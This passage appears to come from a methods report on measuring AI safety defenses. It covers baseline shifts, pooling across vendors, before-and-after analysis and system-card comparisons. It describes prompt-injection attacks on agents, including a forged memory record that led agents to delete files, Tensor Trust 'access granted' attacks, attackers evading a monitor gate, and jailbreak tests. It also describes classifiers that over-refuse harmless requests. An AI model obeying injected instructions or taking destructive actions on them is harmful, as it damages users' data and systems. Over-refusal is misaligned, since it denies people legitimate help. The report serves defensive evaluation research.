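*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defenses on six models that act as office and customer-service agents. The score is the percentage of 580 tasks in which both the agent's answer and its use of tools were correct. About a third of the tasks contained a problem such as missing data or a hidden malicious instruction, so the score measures general reliability more than resistance to attack.

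Adding safety instructions to the prompt changed the score by −0.3 points for GPT-5.2 Pro, +0.3 for Gemini 3 Pro, +0.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 and +5.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Naik and colleagues suggest that extra instructions can introduce noise in models that already behave well. But GPT-5.2 Pro's loss of 0.3 points is about two tasks out of 580, and the agents ran at their vendors' default settings, under which answers can vary from run to run. The instructions probably helped DeepSeek and had no visible effect on the three strongest models, so these results give no good evidence that they harmed any model.

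The other defense checks each tool call before it runs and sends the agent corrections. It raised all six models' scores, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Unlike the advisor in the control room, the checker was always Claude Sonnet 4.5, whichever vendor supplied the agent, so differences in the gain can't come from differences in the checker.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the checks fixed 30 of 151 failed tasks and broke 2 of 429 successful ones. Rerunning the agent with no defense would also change some outcomes, but it should fix about as many tasks as it breaks, so chance probably doesn't explain 30 fixed against 2 broken. A more serious worry is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which supplied the corrections, also helped write the tasks and judged the results. Its corrections may have steered agents toward answers it would later mark as correct.

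### When the undefended risk shifts by vendor

Vendors can also differ in their baseline shift. Gringras tested six models in four configurations and analyzed 60,112 of the 62,808 answers collected. The questions covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy and whether a model refuses the right requests. The model answered directly in one configuration. In the other three, it worked inside a scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly or gives it tools.

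Two of the scaffolds changed the overall share of safe answers by less than a percentage point. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce has the model split a question into parts, answer each part in a separate call, and combine the results. Nobody added or removed a defense, so the entire drop is a shift in the baseline.

| Model | Safe answers when asked directly | Change with map-reduce, in points | Loss recovered by restoring the answer options |
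|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 40% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | 0% |

(Gemini's scores leave out the sycophancy questions because of the discarded answers, so its 89.6% isn't comparable with the other models' scores.)

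If all six models had carried the same filter and an evaluator saw only the defended scores, a drop of 15 points on Claude and none on Llama would look like a filter that works on Llama but fails on Claude. The evaluator also couldn't use Llama's undefended arm in place of Claude's, because that would assume parallel trends between vendors, and here that assumption would be wrong by 16 points.

Much of the loss seems to come from the test's format. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the calls that answered the separate parts rarely received the answer options. Gringras tested this explanation on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions by adding the options to every such call. Map-reduce had reduced Claude Opus 4.6's safe answers from 189 to 157, and restoring the options raised them to 186. The last column of the table gives the share of the loss that each model recovered.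 Llama 4 lost 15 safe answers on these questions and recovered none. The fix also told the model to consider the options, so it changed more than the format, and any remaining loss could have several causes.

The answer format can even change which vendor's model looks safest. On 70 sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 resisted agreeing with the user more often than Claude Opus 4.6 when both chose from a list of answers (57% compared with 42%). When they wrote their own answers, Claude resisted more often (75% compared with 60%). A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the written ones, so the difference in scoring may account for part of the reversal.

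Comparisons across models also depend on each model's starting score. On the full set of sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude's score by 16.8 points, from 49% to about 32%, and raised Llama's by 18.8 points, from 11% to about 30%. Llama could not have dropped 16.8 points because it started at 11%. The scaffold may bring different models to a similar level, much as the backdoor defenses brought differently trained image classifiers to a similar accuracy.

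### Real differences or sampling noise?

Measured effects will vary between vendors even if the defense works equally well on all of them, because each estimate has its own sampling error. Suppose an evaluator tests one defense on five vendors' models and measures effects of −17, −11, −4, +2 and +10 points, each with a standard error of 4. The average is −4. The standard deviation of the five effects is 10.6 points, which combines real differences with noise. Since variances add, the evaluator can subtract the noise:

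true spread² = observed spread² − standard error²

This gives 112.5 − 16 = 96.5, so the true effects have an estimated standard deviation of about 10 points.

To test whether the vendors' true effects differ, the evaluator squares each vendor's distance from the average, divides by the squared standard error and adds up the results. If the true effects were all equal, the total would be around 4, one less than the number of vendors. Here it is 450 ÷ 16, or about 28, and a total at least that large would occur by chance about once in 85,000 tries.

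The same five effects would mean something quite different if they came from smaller tests with a standard error of 10:

| | Standard error of 4 | Standard error of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed spread | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Estimated true spread | 9.8 | 3.5 |
| 95% confidence interval for the true spread | 5 to 30 | 0 to 29 |
| Chance of this much variation if the vendors are identical | 0.001% | 34% |

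With the larger standard error, the apparent harm to the fifth vendor's model could easily be noise. The table also shows that five vendors are too few to estimate the spread well. Even with the precise tests, the true spread could be half or three times the estimate.

A comparison of many models and many attacks needs a similar check. Bhatti and Vaddina simulated results in which some models were safer and some attacks were stronger, but no attack worked unusually well on any particular model. Each simulated cell had as many tests as the real one. In one dataset, 84% of the variation that people had attributed to particular pairings of model and attack was sampling noise. The models' ranking also changed more from one attack to the next in the simulations than in the real data, so these changes were not evidence that some attacks work unusually well on particular models.

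The spread across vendors also depends on the scale. If their undefended ASRs differ, a defense can lower ASR by very different numbers of percentage points while leaving the same fraction of each vendor's undefended ASR. An evaluator should check whether the spread remains on the other scale before looking for something in a vendor's model that interferes with the defense.

### Estimating one vendor's effect

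With real differences between vendors, the average is a poor estimate for any one of them, but each vendor's own result is noisy. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each result toward the average, and moves it further when the result is less precise:

weight = true spread² ÷ (true spread² + standard error²)

pooled estimate = average + weight × (measured effect − average)

With a standard error of 4, the weight is 96.5 ÷ 112.5, or 0.86. The +10 effect shrinks to +8 and the −17 effect to about −15. With a standard error of 10, the weight is only 0.11, and the +10 becomes −2.4. The best guess would then be that the defense slightly helps that vendor's model, although the measured effect on that model was harmful.

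Partial pooling is most useful when the evaluator could test some vendors only briefly. It also pulls the most extreme results toward the average, and these are the results that people tend to quote and that are most likely to be partly due to luck. But it assumes that nothing known in advance sets one vendor apart. If one vendor's service already includes a similar filter, its result belongs in a separate group rather than in the average.

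### Predicting the effect on a new vendor

Someone whose vendor wasn't in the study needs a prediction interval, which gives the range in which one new vendor's true effect is likely to fall. A confidence interval for the average is narrower because it ignores how far individual vendors lie from that average. For the five vendors with a standard error of 4, there are three different intervals:

| What the interval covers | 95% interval, in points |
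|---|---|
| The average effect on these five vendors | −7.5 to −0.5 |
| The average effect on all similar vendors | −17 to +9 |
| The effect on one new vendor | −34 to +26 |

The evaluator can conclude with some confidence that the defense helped these five vendors on average, but can infer very little about its effect on a sixth. If the true effects follow a bell curve with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 10, the defense would raise the ASR for about a third of vendors.

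The prediction interval comes from

average ± t × √(true spread² + standard error of the average²)

The standard error of the average is the observed spread divided by the square root of the number of vendors. Here it is 10.6 ÷ √5, or 4.7. The multiplier t is 2.78 for five vendors and falls toward 1.96 as the number of vendors grows.

Gringras's published 95% interval for the average effect of map-reduce across six models is −8.1 to −6.4 points, which is narrow because it is based on tens of thousands of answers. The six separate effects have a standard deviation of about 7 points, very little of it due to sampling error, so the formula gives a much wider rough prediction interval for a seventh model, from −27 to +13 points. The study shows beyond reasonable doubt that map-reduce lowered the average score of these models on these tests, but a developer using another model would still have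 to test map-reduce on that model.

### Leaving one vendor out

In a simpler check, the evaluator leaves out each vendor in turn and predicts its result from the average of the others. This method does not assume a normal distribution.

| Vendor left out | Average of the other four | Error in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| −17 | −0.75 | 16.25 |
| −11 | −2.25 | 8.75 |
| −4 | −4 | 0 |
| +2 | −5.5 | 7.5 |
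| +10 | −7.5 | 17.5 |

For these vendors, predictions based on the average miss by a mean of 10 points, which is worse than the 8.8-point miss from predicting that the defense has no effect on any of them.

The middle column also shows whether the overall result depends on one vendor. The average stays negative whichever vendor is left out, though it is close to zero without the first. Gringras had particular reason to check the results without Claude Opus 4.6, having used that model to build much of the test software. Leaving it out reduced the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6. The main finding held, but the small losses under the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant.

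In one of Bhatti and Vaddina's analyses, the direction of the effect depended on a single model. They considered a defense that checks whether an agent mentions noticing a malicious instruction and, if it doesn't, hands the task to a fallback model. An attacker could try to evade this defense by choosing the wording that agents are least likely to mention. The researchers estimated that such an attacker would lower the rate of harm by 4.9 to 10.6 points, because one of the fallback models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted nearly all of the wordings. When that model was excluded, the same attacker raised the rate of harm by 2.3 to 8.9 points. These estimates were pieced together from logged runs, not tests of a working system, but they show why a study of several models should also report its result with each model left out in turn.

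When a study includes several models from one vendor, the evaluator should leave them all out at once. These models may share training data, safety methods and filters, so if only one is left out, the others could make the prediction look better than it would be for an untested vendor. Timm and colleagues, for example, tested seven models from only four vendors.

When most of the uncertainty in the average comes from differences between vendors, as in the five-vendor example, testing more vendors is a better use of the budget than running more prompts on each model. The standard error of the average in that example is 4.7 points. Running four times as many prompts on each model would reduce it only to about 4.5. Spending the same money on 20 vendors, with the original number of prompts each, would reduce it to about 2.4. An evaluator who cares about only one vendor will get a more precise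 estimate by running all the prompts, in both arms, on that vendor's model.

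## Judging a defense from before-and-after data in live systems

In a laboratory, an evaluator decides which runs get the defense, but a company with a live system has often turned it on for everyone at once and may be unwilling to switch off a working filter just to measure it. The evaluator then has only records from before and after the defense was turned on.

Directly comparing the periods before and after a defense is introduced can be misleading. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warns people about potentially concerning chatbot responses. The study recorded participants' conversations for a week without warnings and then for a week with them. If people were more careful in the second week, the warnings could be the reason, but so could a change in the chatbot or knowing that researchers were watching.

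*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimated that the risk from deepfakes fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020, and concluded that the update worked. By the same method, it estimated that the risk rose by 1.77 standard deviations around Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, and it suggests that the challenge helped people discover new ways to cause harm. That may be true, but the evidence that the challenge raised the risk is about as strong as the evidence that TikTok's policy lowered it.

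### Checking for parallel trends

A comparison group that didn't get the defense can show how much the risk was changing anyway. This works only if the groups have parallel trends, meaning that without the defense, both groups' risk would have changed by the same amount. Evaluators can't confirm this assumption directly, but they can look for signs that it is wrong.

The obvious check is whether the groups moved together before the change. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) studied whether optimizing web pages for AI search brought them more visitors from ChatGPT. Before the change, the pages' share of those visitors was already growing by 2.7% a week. A regression that allowed for this trend estimated a further 82% jump at the time of the change (p = 0.001).

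The study then repeated the analysis at placebo dates, pretending that the change had happened earlier. The largest break at a placebo date was slightly bigger than the real one, and comparing the real break with all the placebo breaks gave a p-value of 0.16. The regression had made the evidence look much stronger than it was, because the data fluctuated sharply even when nobody had changed anything.

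The number of placebo dates limits how strong the evidence can be. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) used 19 placebo dates to study a new policy on the social network Weibo. The rise in substantive corrections exceeded the estimates at all 19 dates, but the smallest possible p-value with that many dates was 1 in 20, or 0.05.

Placebo dates can also test the comparison group. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compared ordinary Reddit communities with adult ones to estimate the effect of Google's AI summaries. It used three earlier events as placebo dates for two outcomes. Five of the six estimates were not significant, but the number of people commenting diverged between the two groups around Reddit's stock market launch (p = 0.003). Something other than AI summaries can therefore affect the groups differently, at least for that outcome.

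*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied a safeguard in real use. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill against sharing intimate images without consent, and within a week a major deepfake pornography site, MrDeepfakes, shut down. For each of three other sites, the researchers combined activity for other kinds of pornographic content into a synthetic control, a weighted average chosen to match deepfake activity before the two events. Afterward, deepfake activity on all three sites was at or above the level predicted from the control.

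These results suggest that activity moved to other sites, but they don't show how much of the change was due to the bill and how much to the shutdown. Whether total activity fell depends on how much disappeared with MrDeepfakes. On one site, posting had already risen before either event. Users may have anticipated the bill, or that site may have been on a different trend. If it was on a different trend, its later rise is weaker evidence of an effect.

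### What happened when players changed a breached defense

*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applied difference-in-differences to defenses against prompt injection in Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023. Each player wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account, and other players tried to make the model reply "access granted." Players could read every attack on their own account and change their defense at any time.

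The researchers grouped near-identical attack texts into families. When a family first broke into an account, the researchers followed that family's later attacks for a week, before and after the owner changed the defense. They compared the results with those of the same family's attacks on other players over the same periods.

| Target of the attacks | ASR before the change | ASR after the change | Difference |
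|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a changed defense | 54% | 24% | −30 |
| Other defenders | 30% | 28% | −2 |

The raw DiD is −30 − (−2), or −28 points. A negative number means that changing the defense helped. The game has no undefended arm, so the result doesn't measure how much protection the old or new defense gave compared with no defense.

Chen and colleagues report a smaller drop of 24.5 points, partly because they used fewer breaches. The 54% and 24% come from 218 breaches that were followed by attacks on the account both before and after the change. A DiD for each breach also requires attacks on other defenders in both periods, and only 203 of the 218 had them.

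The weighting also differs. The raw rates count every attack equally, so a breach with 2 attacks before the change and 500 after it has little influence on the 54% but a lot on the 24%. The researchers instead calculated a DiD for each breach and gave more weight to breaches with many attacks in all four cells, so a breach like this one gets little weight. This comparison is fairer because each breach has the same weight before and after the change.

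The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 13.3 to 36.2 points, and five attack families carry 45% of the weight. The estimate also depends on what counts as the same attack. It is 16.5 points with a looser definition of a family and 47.4 points for exact copies of successful attack text. Owners may have fixed the weakness they had just seen without making their systems much safer against variations on it.

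### Would success have fallen anyway?

People often change a defense just after it has done unusually badly. If bad luck was part of the reason, the next results will tend to be better even if the change had no effect. This is called regression to the mean.

In a hypothetical system, 1,000 identical accounts each have a defense that lets through 30% of attacks at random. Each account faces two attacks. The owner changes the defense only if both succeed, which happens in about 90 accounts, and the change has no effect.

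| Accounts | ASR before | ASR after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 with a changed defense | 100% | 30% | −70 |
| 910 others | 23% | 30% | +7 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is −77 points for a change that has no effect. The comparison group makes the error worse because the other accounts had been luckier than average, and their results also returned to normal.

The Tensor Trust analysis avoids the most obvious form of this problem. Its "before" period starts after the first break-in, so the 54% excludes that attack. But some owners may have acted only after further break-ins, which the 54% includes. Comparing them with the other defenders can't correct for this, because those defenders weren't selected for having just suffered a break-in.

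Accounts that were breached but kept the same defense are a better guide. Later attacks from the same family succeeded against them 55% of the time, compared with 54% for the other breached accounts before they changed their defenses. If success usually fell without a change in defense, the 55% should have been lower. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the 55% could come mostly from attacks soon after the breach, and many of these accounts belonged to players who had stopped playing. A closer test would give each unchanged account a placebo date, based on how long a similar owner waited before changing defenses, and compare the account's ASR before and after that date.

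### Attackers who move and attacks that spread

The attackers could also choose whether to keep attacking an account after its owner changed the defense. If the most skilled ones gave up, the remaining attacks would be weaker and the new defense would look more effective than it was. If only the most determined ones stayed, it would look less effective than it was.

Attackers who leave a defended account may try others, which can raise the ASR in the comparison group and make the DiD look more favorable. In the game, breached owners could also raise it by reusing attacks. Among those who returned within a week of a breach, 45% used the attack that had beaten them against someone else. The other defenders' ASR barely changed, so there is little sign of a large distortion, but opposite effects can cancel out in an average. A company should also count successful attacks across all its accounts,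 because protecting one customer by sending attackers to another may not reduce total harm.

Even without these problems, the DiD would mix the effects of different kinds of change. Most owners rewrote their instructions, but 7% of the changes switched the underlying model.

The results are decent evidence that changing a breached defense helped against similar attacks, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. Chen and colleagues recommend testing revised defenses against a fixed set of attacks. Running the same attacks against the old and new versions would prevent the owners' choice of timing and the attackers' choice of target from affecting the comparison.

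### When the vendor's model changes

A live system can become safer or more dangerous without any action by the company that uses it, because the vendor may change the model. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, gave agents a tool for deleting files and planted a forged record in their memory with instructions to use it. With no added defense, GPT-5.4 deleted the files in 100% of runs in July 2026 and in none of 150 runs on August 19. GPT-5.2 deleted them in 0% of runs in July, 24.2% on August 14 and 9.3% on August 16.

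The scripts and prompt wording also differed between some of these tests, so Leong doesn't attribute the changes to time alone. In October, GPT-5.4 was vulnerable again in a rerun of an earlier script, with deletions in all 149 valid runs. Even within one period, the same model name can refer to different systems. Under matching conditions, GPT-4.1 deleted files in 16 of 74 runs on one of the vendor's server configurations and in 1 of 126 on another.

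Other studies kept the test more constant. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) asked the same version of GPT-4o an identical moral question on two dates. The model answered "yes" 30.3% of the time on March 5 and 14% on March 14, and the rate was stable within each session. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as many harmful behaviors as helpful ones in August 2025, but the reverse in October. ChatGPT-4o's results on the same test stayed about the same, so a change in the test is a less likely explanation.

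Some difference in results between dates is normal, even when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an earlier study in which the same model version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. An evaluator should therefore measure how much results vary between runs on the same day before concluding that a model has drifted.

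Drift can invalidate a test of a defense. If an evaluator had run GPT-5.4 without a filter in July and with one on August 19, the attack success rate would have fallen from 100% to 0% even if the filter did nothing. Running both arms on August 19 would have kept the evaluator from crediting the filter with that drop. But both arms would have shown 0%, so the evaluator would have needed a different attack to learn anything about the filter.

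A broken defense can appear to recover in the same way. Leong found an attack that got past the strongest prompt-based defense on GPT-4.1-mini, but the attack later stopped working on that model. Anyone who retested only the defended model would have seen a perfect score and might have concluded that the defense was sound.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by rerunning both arms in the same window, with their runs shuffled together, whenever either arm needs retesting. A company that can't switch off a filter for its customers can usually send test attacks to a private copy of the system that lacks the filter. Both arms also need rerunning when a planned upgrade changes the model. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than the versions they replaced.

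### What existing logs can show

Evaluators can sometimes use existing logs instead of new runs. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) considered agents with a monitor that scores each action's risk and a gate that ends the run if the score is too high. If a log includes every score, an evaluator can work out where a stricter gate would have ended each run. The log must also record when any harm occurred, because a gate can't prevent harm that occurred before it ended the run.

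This works only in one direction, because a strict gate's log doesn't record what would have happened after the actions it blocked. A company that already runs a strict gate therefore can't calculate its undefended attack success rate (ASR) from its own logs.

Gates that refuse an action but let the agent try again are harder to judge. In one experiment, a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether either of two such gates was acceptable. The researchers restored the system to the moment of each refusal and reran only those cases. They reached the same decisions as live tests would have, with about half as many calls to the agent. The method assumes that nothing else changes, including the vendor's model, and that knowing about the gate doesn't change the agent's behavior. When the researchers told the agent about the gate, their predictions no longer matched the live runs.

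### Randomized and staggered introductions

A company that plans ahead can avoid many of these problems by turning the defense on for a random half of its accounts. The two groups will then differ only by chance, and a vendor's update will reach both.

The company should randomize by account or customer, not by request. If each request has a 50% chance of going through the filter, an attacker who sends the same request three times has an 87.5% chance of avoiding the filter at least once. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomization based on how participants can affect each other. It also recommends fixing the model version, though the GPT-4o results suggest fixing the version may not be enough with a vendor's service.

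Some randomized trials have tested safeguards with human participants. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) built a public game in which people try to extract a password from defended models, and released 279,000 of their attacks. Their main measure of security is the share of attackers who never succeed, which suits live systems because real attackers learn from failure and try again. *Are You Sure?* (2026) randomly assigned 303 people using AI agents to one of three guardrails. The most passive was a single warning at the start. This design can show which guardrail works best, but measuring the full effect of any of them would require a group with no guardrail.

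If leaving half the accounts unprotected is unacceptable, the company can introduce the defense in stages, in random order. Each week, it compares accounts that have just received the defense with those still waiting. Accounts that got it earlier are a poor comparison if its effect changes over time. For example, suppose a filter cuts the ASR from 40% to 10% in a new group while the waiting group stays at 40%. The estimated effect is −30 points. If attackers have meanwhile learned to evade the filter in the first group, raising its ASR from 10% to 20%, using that group as the comparison would subtract its 10-point rise and give an estimate of −40 points.

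The start date also needs to be clear. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied an AI feature that the platform tested for about six months before its full launch. The researchers used the start of testing as their start date because they didn't know how the testing period differed from the launch. A company introducing a safeguard can avoid this uncertainty by recording which accounts have it each day.

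Removing a defense also tests it, because the risk should rise again if the defense was reducing it. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (2025) used a reversal to study a LinkedIn policy on AI training data, and found that the job market recovered only gradually after the company restored its policy. Attacks could also return slowly, because attackers who gave up may not notice that the defense is gone. A low ASR in the first week after a rollback is therefore weak evidence that the defense was unnecessary.

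## How often published claims confuse the two, and how to check one

No published audit appears to have counted how often safety researchers blame a defense for a baseline shift, or overlook a weakened defense because the baseline moved too. Several audits of related mistakes show how easily the confusion can arise, but they cover different kinds of research and errors, so they don't give an overall error rate.

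### Claims that depended on undertrained models

Xu and colleagues' audit of papers on backdoor defenses is the closest thing to a direct count. BackdoorBench, a benchmark for these defenses, has a faulty training schedule that leaves models undertrained for three of its sixteen attacks, including WaNet. To see whether published claims depended on this flaw, the team collected 252 papers that cite the benchmark. One researcher read in full the 48 that proposed a defense against a backdoor already in a model. The team couldn't obtain another 11 papers published only in journals.

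In 2 of the 48 papers, a claim that the defense did not harm accuracy depended decisively on the undertrained models. One of these defenses, TSBD, seemed to raise average accuracy over eight attacks from 91.34% to 91.70%. Without the undertrained models, it lowers the average from 91.46% to 91.21%. The paper on the other defense, CGD, attributes a 3.4-point accuracy gain on WaNet to identifying and unlearning poisoned data. When Xu and colleagues ran CGD, it raised accuracy by 3.69 points on the poisoned model and by 2.43 points on a matching model that was never poisoned. About two thirds of the gain therefore did not come from removing a backdoor.

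A looser definition of dependence raises the count from two papers to five. Only 13 of the 48 papers reused the benchmark's poisoned models, so 2 in 48 probably understates how often the problem misled researchers who were exposed to it. None of the 48 mentions that the models were undertrained. One person coded every paper, so we don't know how often a second reader would have agreed.

The same study checked the six papers behind the main defenses and the rating it used, and none ran its defense on a model that had never been poisoned. Those six are not a sample of the field. Xu and colleagues list three other works that ran this comparison, one of which recommends that everyone run it.

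Jailbreak research can have the same gap. A review reproduced in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) criticizes a study that tested several defenses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against multi-turn human attacks. According to the reviewer, the study did not report the attack success rate (ASR) of the undefended model under those attacks, which made it hard to tell how much protection the defenses added. One review is not enough to establish how common this omission is.

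### Pitfalls that could cause the confusion

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then resolved their disagreements. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained.

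It would be easy to cite this as evidence that safety studies usually lack proper controls, but a missing undefended arm is not among the nine pitfalls. They are:

- poisoned training data
- inaccurate labels produced by models
- test data leaking into training
- models degrading after training on other models' output
- reliance on irrelevant features
- inputs cut short
- sensitivity to the wording of prompts
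- conclusions about one model drawn from another
- failure to identify the exact model tested

About half of the papers also use language models for other security work, such as finding software bugs, and many of those would have no defense to switch off.

The most common pitfall was failing to identify the exact model, which affected 53 papers throughout and nine more in part. None of them discussed it. This can create a false defense effect. Evertz and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on each of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured attack success rates of 4.6% and 16.1%. If an evaluator unknowingly used the safer version for the undefended arm and the other for the defended arm, a useless defense would seem to raise the attack success rate by 11.5 points.

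Zhang and colleagues checked how easy it would be for released test code to give a filter the plain request behind a disguised attack. They read the code of four more testing programs and a widely used benchmark. The benchmark stores the plain request next to the attacker's version without marking which is which. One program also stores both, but its defense never reads the plain request. In another, the mistake can't happen because the defense reads only the model's output.

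The researchers found no published score that the problem had inflated. The only inflated results they found came from their own tests of ECSO. Their audit is therefore evidence of a hazard in how the software stores attacks, not of widespread error.

In many studies, a real DiD would also be hard to tell from noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That review covered benchmarks in general, so the figure for tests of defenses could be higher or lower.

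### Did five jailbreak defenses backfire?

The audit of jailbreak defenses by Pratap and colleagues seems to show that defenses often do harm. The researchers tested five defenses against single-message attacks on six models. In 11 of the 30 combinations, the model's ASR was higher with the defense than without it, and this happened at least once for every defense.

| Defense | Models with a higher ASR | Largest rise, in points | What the defense does to the prompt |
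|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 2 of 6 | 14 | Scrambles some characters |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 1 of 6 | 12 | Hides some words and has the model fill them in |
| Erase-and-Check | 3 of 6 | 11 | Blocks it or leaves it alone |
| Semantic Smoothing | 3 of 6 | 8 | Rewords it |
| Perplexity filter | 2 of 6 | 5 | Blocks it or leaves it alone |

In Pratap and colleagues' results, 5 of the 11 rises on models that had refused every undefended attack occurred with Erase-and-Check or the perplexity filter. Erase-and-Check deletes parts of a prompt and has a safety filter judge what remains, while the perplexity filter looks for statistically unusual text. If these defenses worked as described, neither could make a model answer an attack it would otherwise refuse. This makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that the defenses alone caused the rises.

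The largest of those five differences, from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1, is hard to explain by chance. With 100 prompts in each arm, two runs with the same true ASR would differ by that much in fewer than one in a thousand tries. Something other than the defense probably changed between the runs, such as a setting or the way the software handled responses.

The same unknown difference could have affected the other six rises, including SmoothLLM's on Phi-4. That rise has a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for 30 comparisons. SmoothLLM may still have harmed Phi-4, since scrambled text could plausibly interfere with a model's refusals, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Running both arms side by side several times would be a better test.

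The count of 11 also exaggerates how often defenses backfire. Seven of the rises came from models with an undefended ASR of 0%, where any change must be a rise. Three of the defenses lowered the average ASR across the six models and two raised it, all by less than 3 percentage points.

### How to count the mistake directly

A direct count should sample claims instead of papers, because one paper can make several. Researchers could list every paper and system card from a given year that reports a change in a defended ASR, then draw claims from that list at random. Two people would code each claim independently and report how often they agreed. For each claim, they would fill in a sheet like this:

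| Item | What the coder records |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact wording, and whether it blames the defense, the attacks or both |
| Condition | What changed between the tests, including accidental changes |
| Cells | Which of the four rates the source gives, and the number of cases behind each |
| Match | Whether the arms shared the same cases, model version, settings and dates |
| Scale | Whether the conclusion holds in points, shares and odds |
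| Estimate | The baseline shift and the DiD, each with a confidence interval |
| Verdict | Correct, blames the defense for a baseline shift, blames the attacks for a weakened defense, or undetermined |

Coders need the "undetermined" verdict because a claim with a missing cell could be right by luck. Suppose they code 200 claims. Of these, 80 have all four cells, and 8 of those 80 are wrong. The error rate is 10% among the complete claims, but the overall rate could be anywhere from 4% to 64%, depending on how many of the other 120 are wrong.

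The incomplete claims are probably wrong more often, because the people who made them had less chance to notice a mistake. To estimate how often, the researchers could pick 30 of them at random and run the missing cells. If 12 of the 30 were wrong, the overall estimate would be 28%. Because the sample is small, the range would be about 19% to 39%, which is still much narrower than 4% to 64%.

### What recent system cards compare

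A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has much of what an evaluator needs. According to VentureBeat, the card reports how often prompt injection attacks succeed by the type of system the agent works in, the number of attempts, and whether safeguards are on.

Developers often highlight a different comparison, either between a new model and an old one or between two kinds of attack. The examples below come from The Decoder's coverage of Anthropic's card for Opus 5, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra.

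| Model | Reported result | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | After 15 prompt injection attempts, an ASR of 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 without its safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | An ASR of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones | Both kinds of attack on a version without the safety training |
| GPT-6 Astra | Significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra without its new safety training |

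Comparing successive models helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but it can't show which change made the new model safer. OpenAI links Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol to new training techniques, and that may be right. But Astra is also more capable, and could have resisted more attacks even without them.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built. GPT-Red also generated the direct attacks in the test, so their 0.05% success rate mainly shows that the model resists an attacker like the one it trained against. Indirect attacks, which arrive in material that an agent reads, succeeded more often. As with any change of attack, this could mean that the training helps less against them or that they work better on any model. Testing both kinds of attack with and without the GPT-Red training would separate these explanations.

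Evaluators also need to decide which safeguards to switch off. OpenAI describes its protection against cyber abuse as trained refusals, automatic classifiers and offline detection. Testing every combination of refusal training and classifiers, each on or off, takes four arms in every condition. Offline detection is harder to include because it can act after an attack has succeeded, so its benefit would have to be measured by how much harm an attacker does over time.

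Even the strictness of a filter can change from one model to the next. Anthropic gave the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 a larger safety margin than those for earlier models, so they are more likely to catch harmful requests but also to block harmless ones. A lower ASR for Fable 5 could come partly from that choice, so a fair comparison also needs the refusal rate for harmless requests. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports both effects. Anthropic found that the model refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more requests that it should accept.

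A reported zero in a system card needs careful reading. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 2.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Gringras proposes that model cards include a table of safety rates, with a row for each type of test and a column for each way of deploying the model. One number can hide a lot of variation. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered the share of safe answers by 1 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. If developers reported each rate both with and without safeguards, readers could calculate a DiD for any change in deployment.

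### When a developer won't publish undefended results

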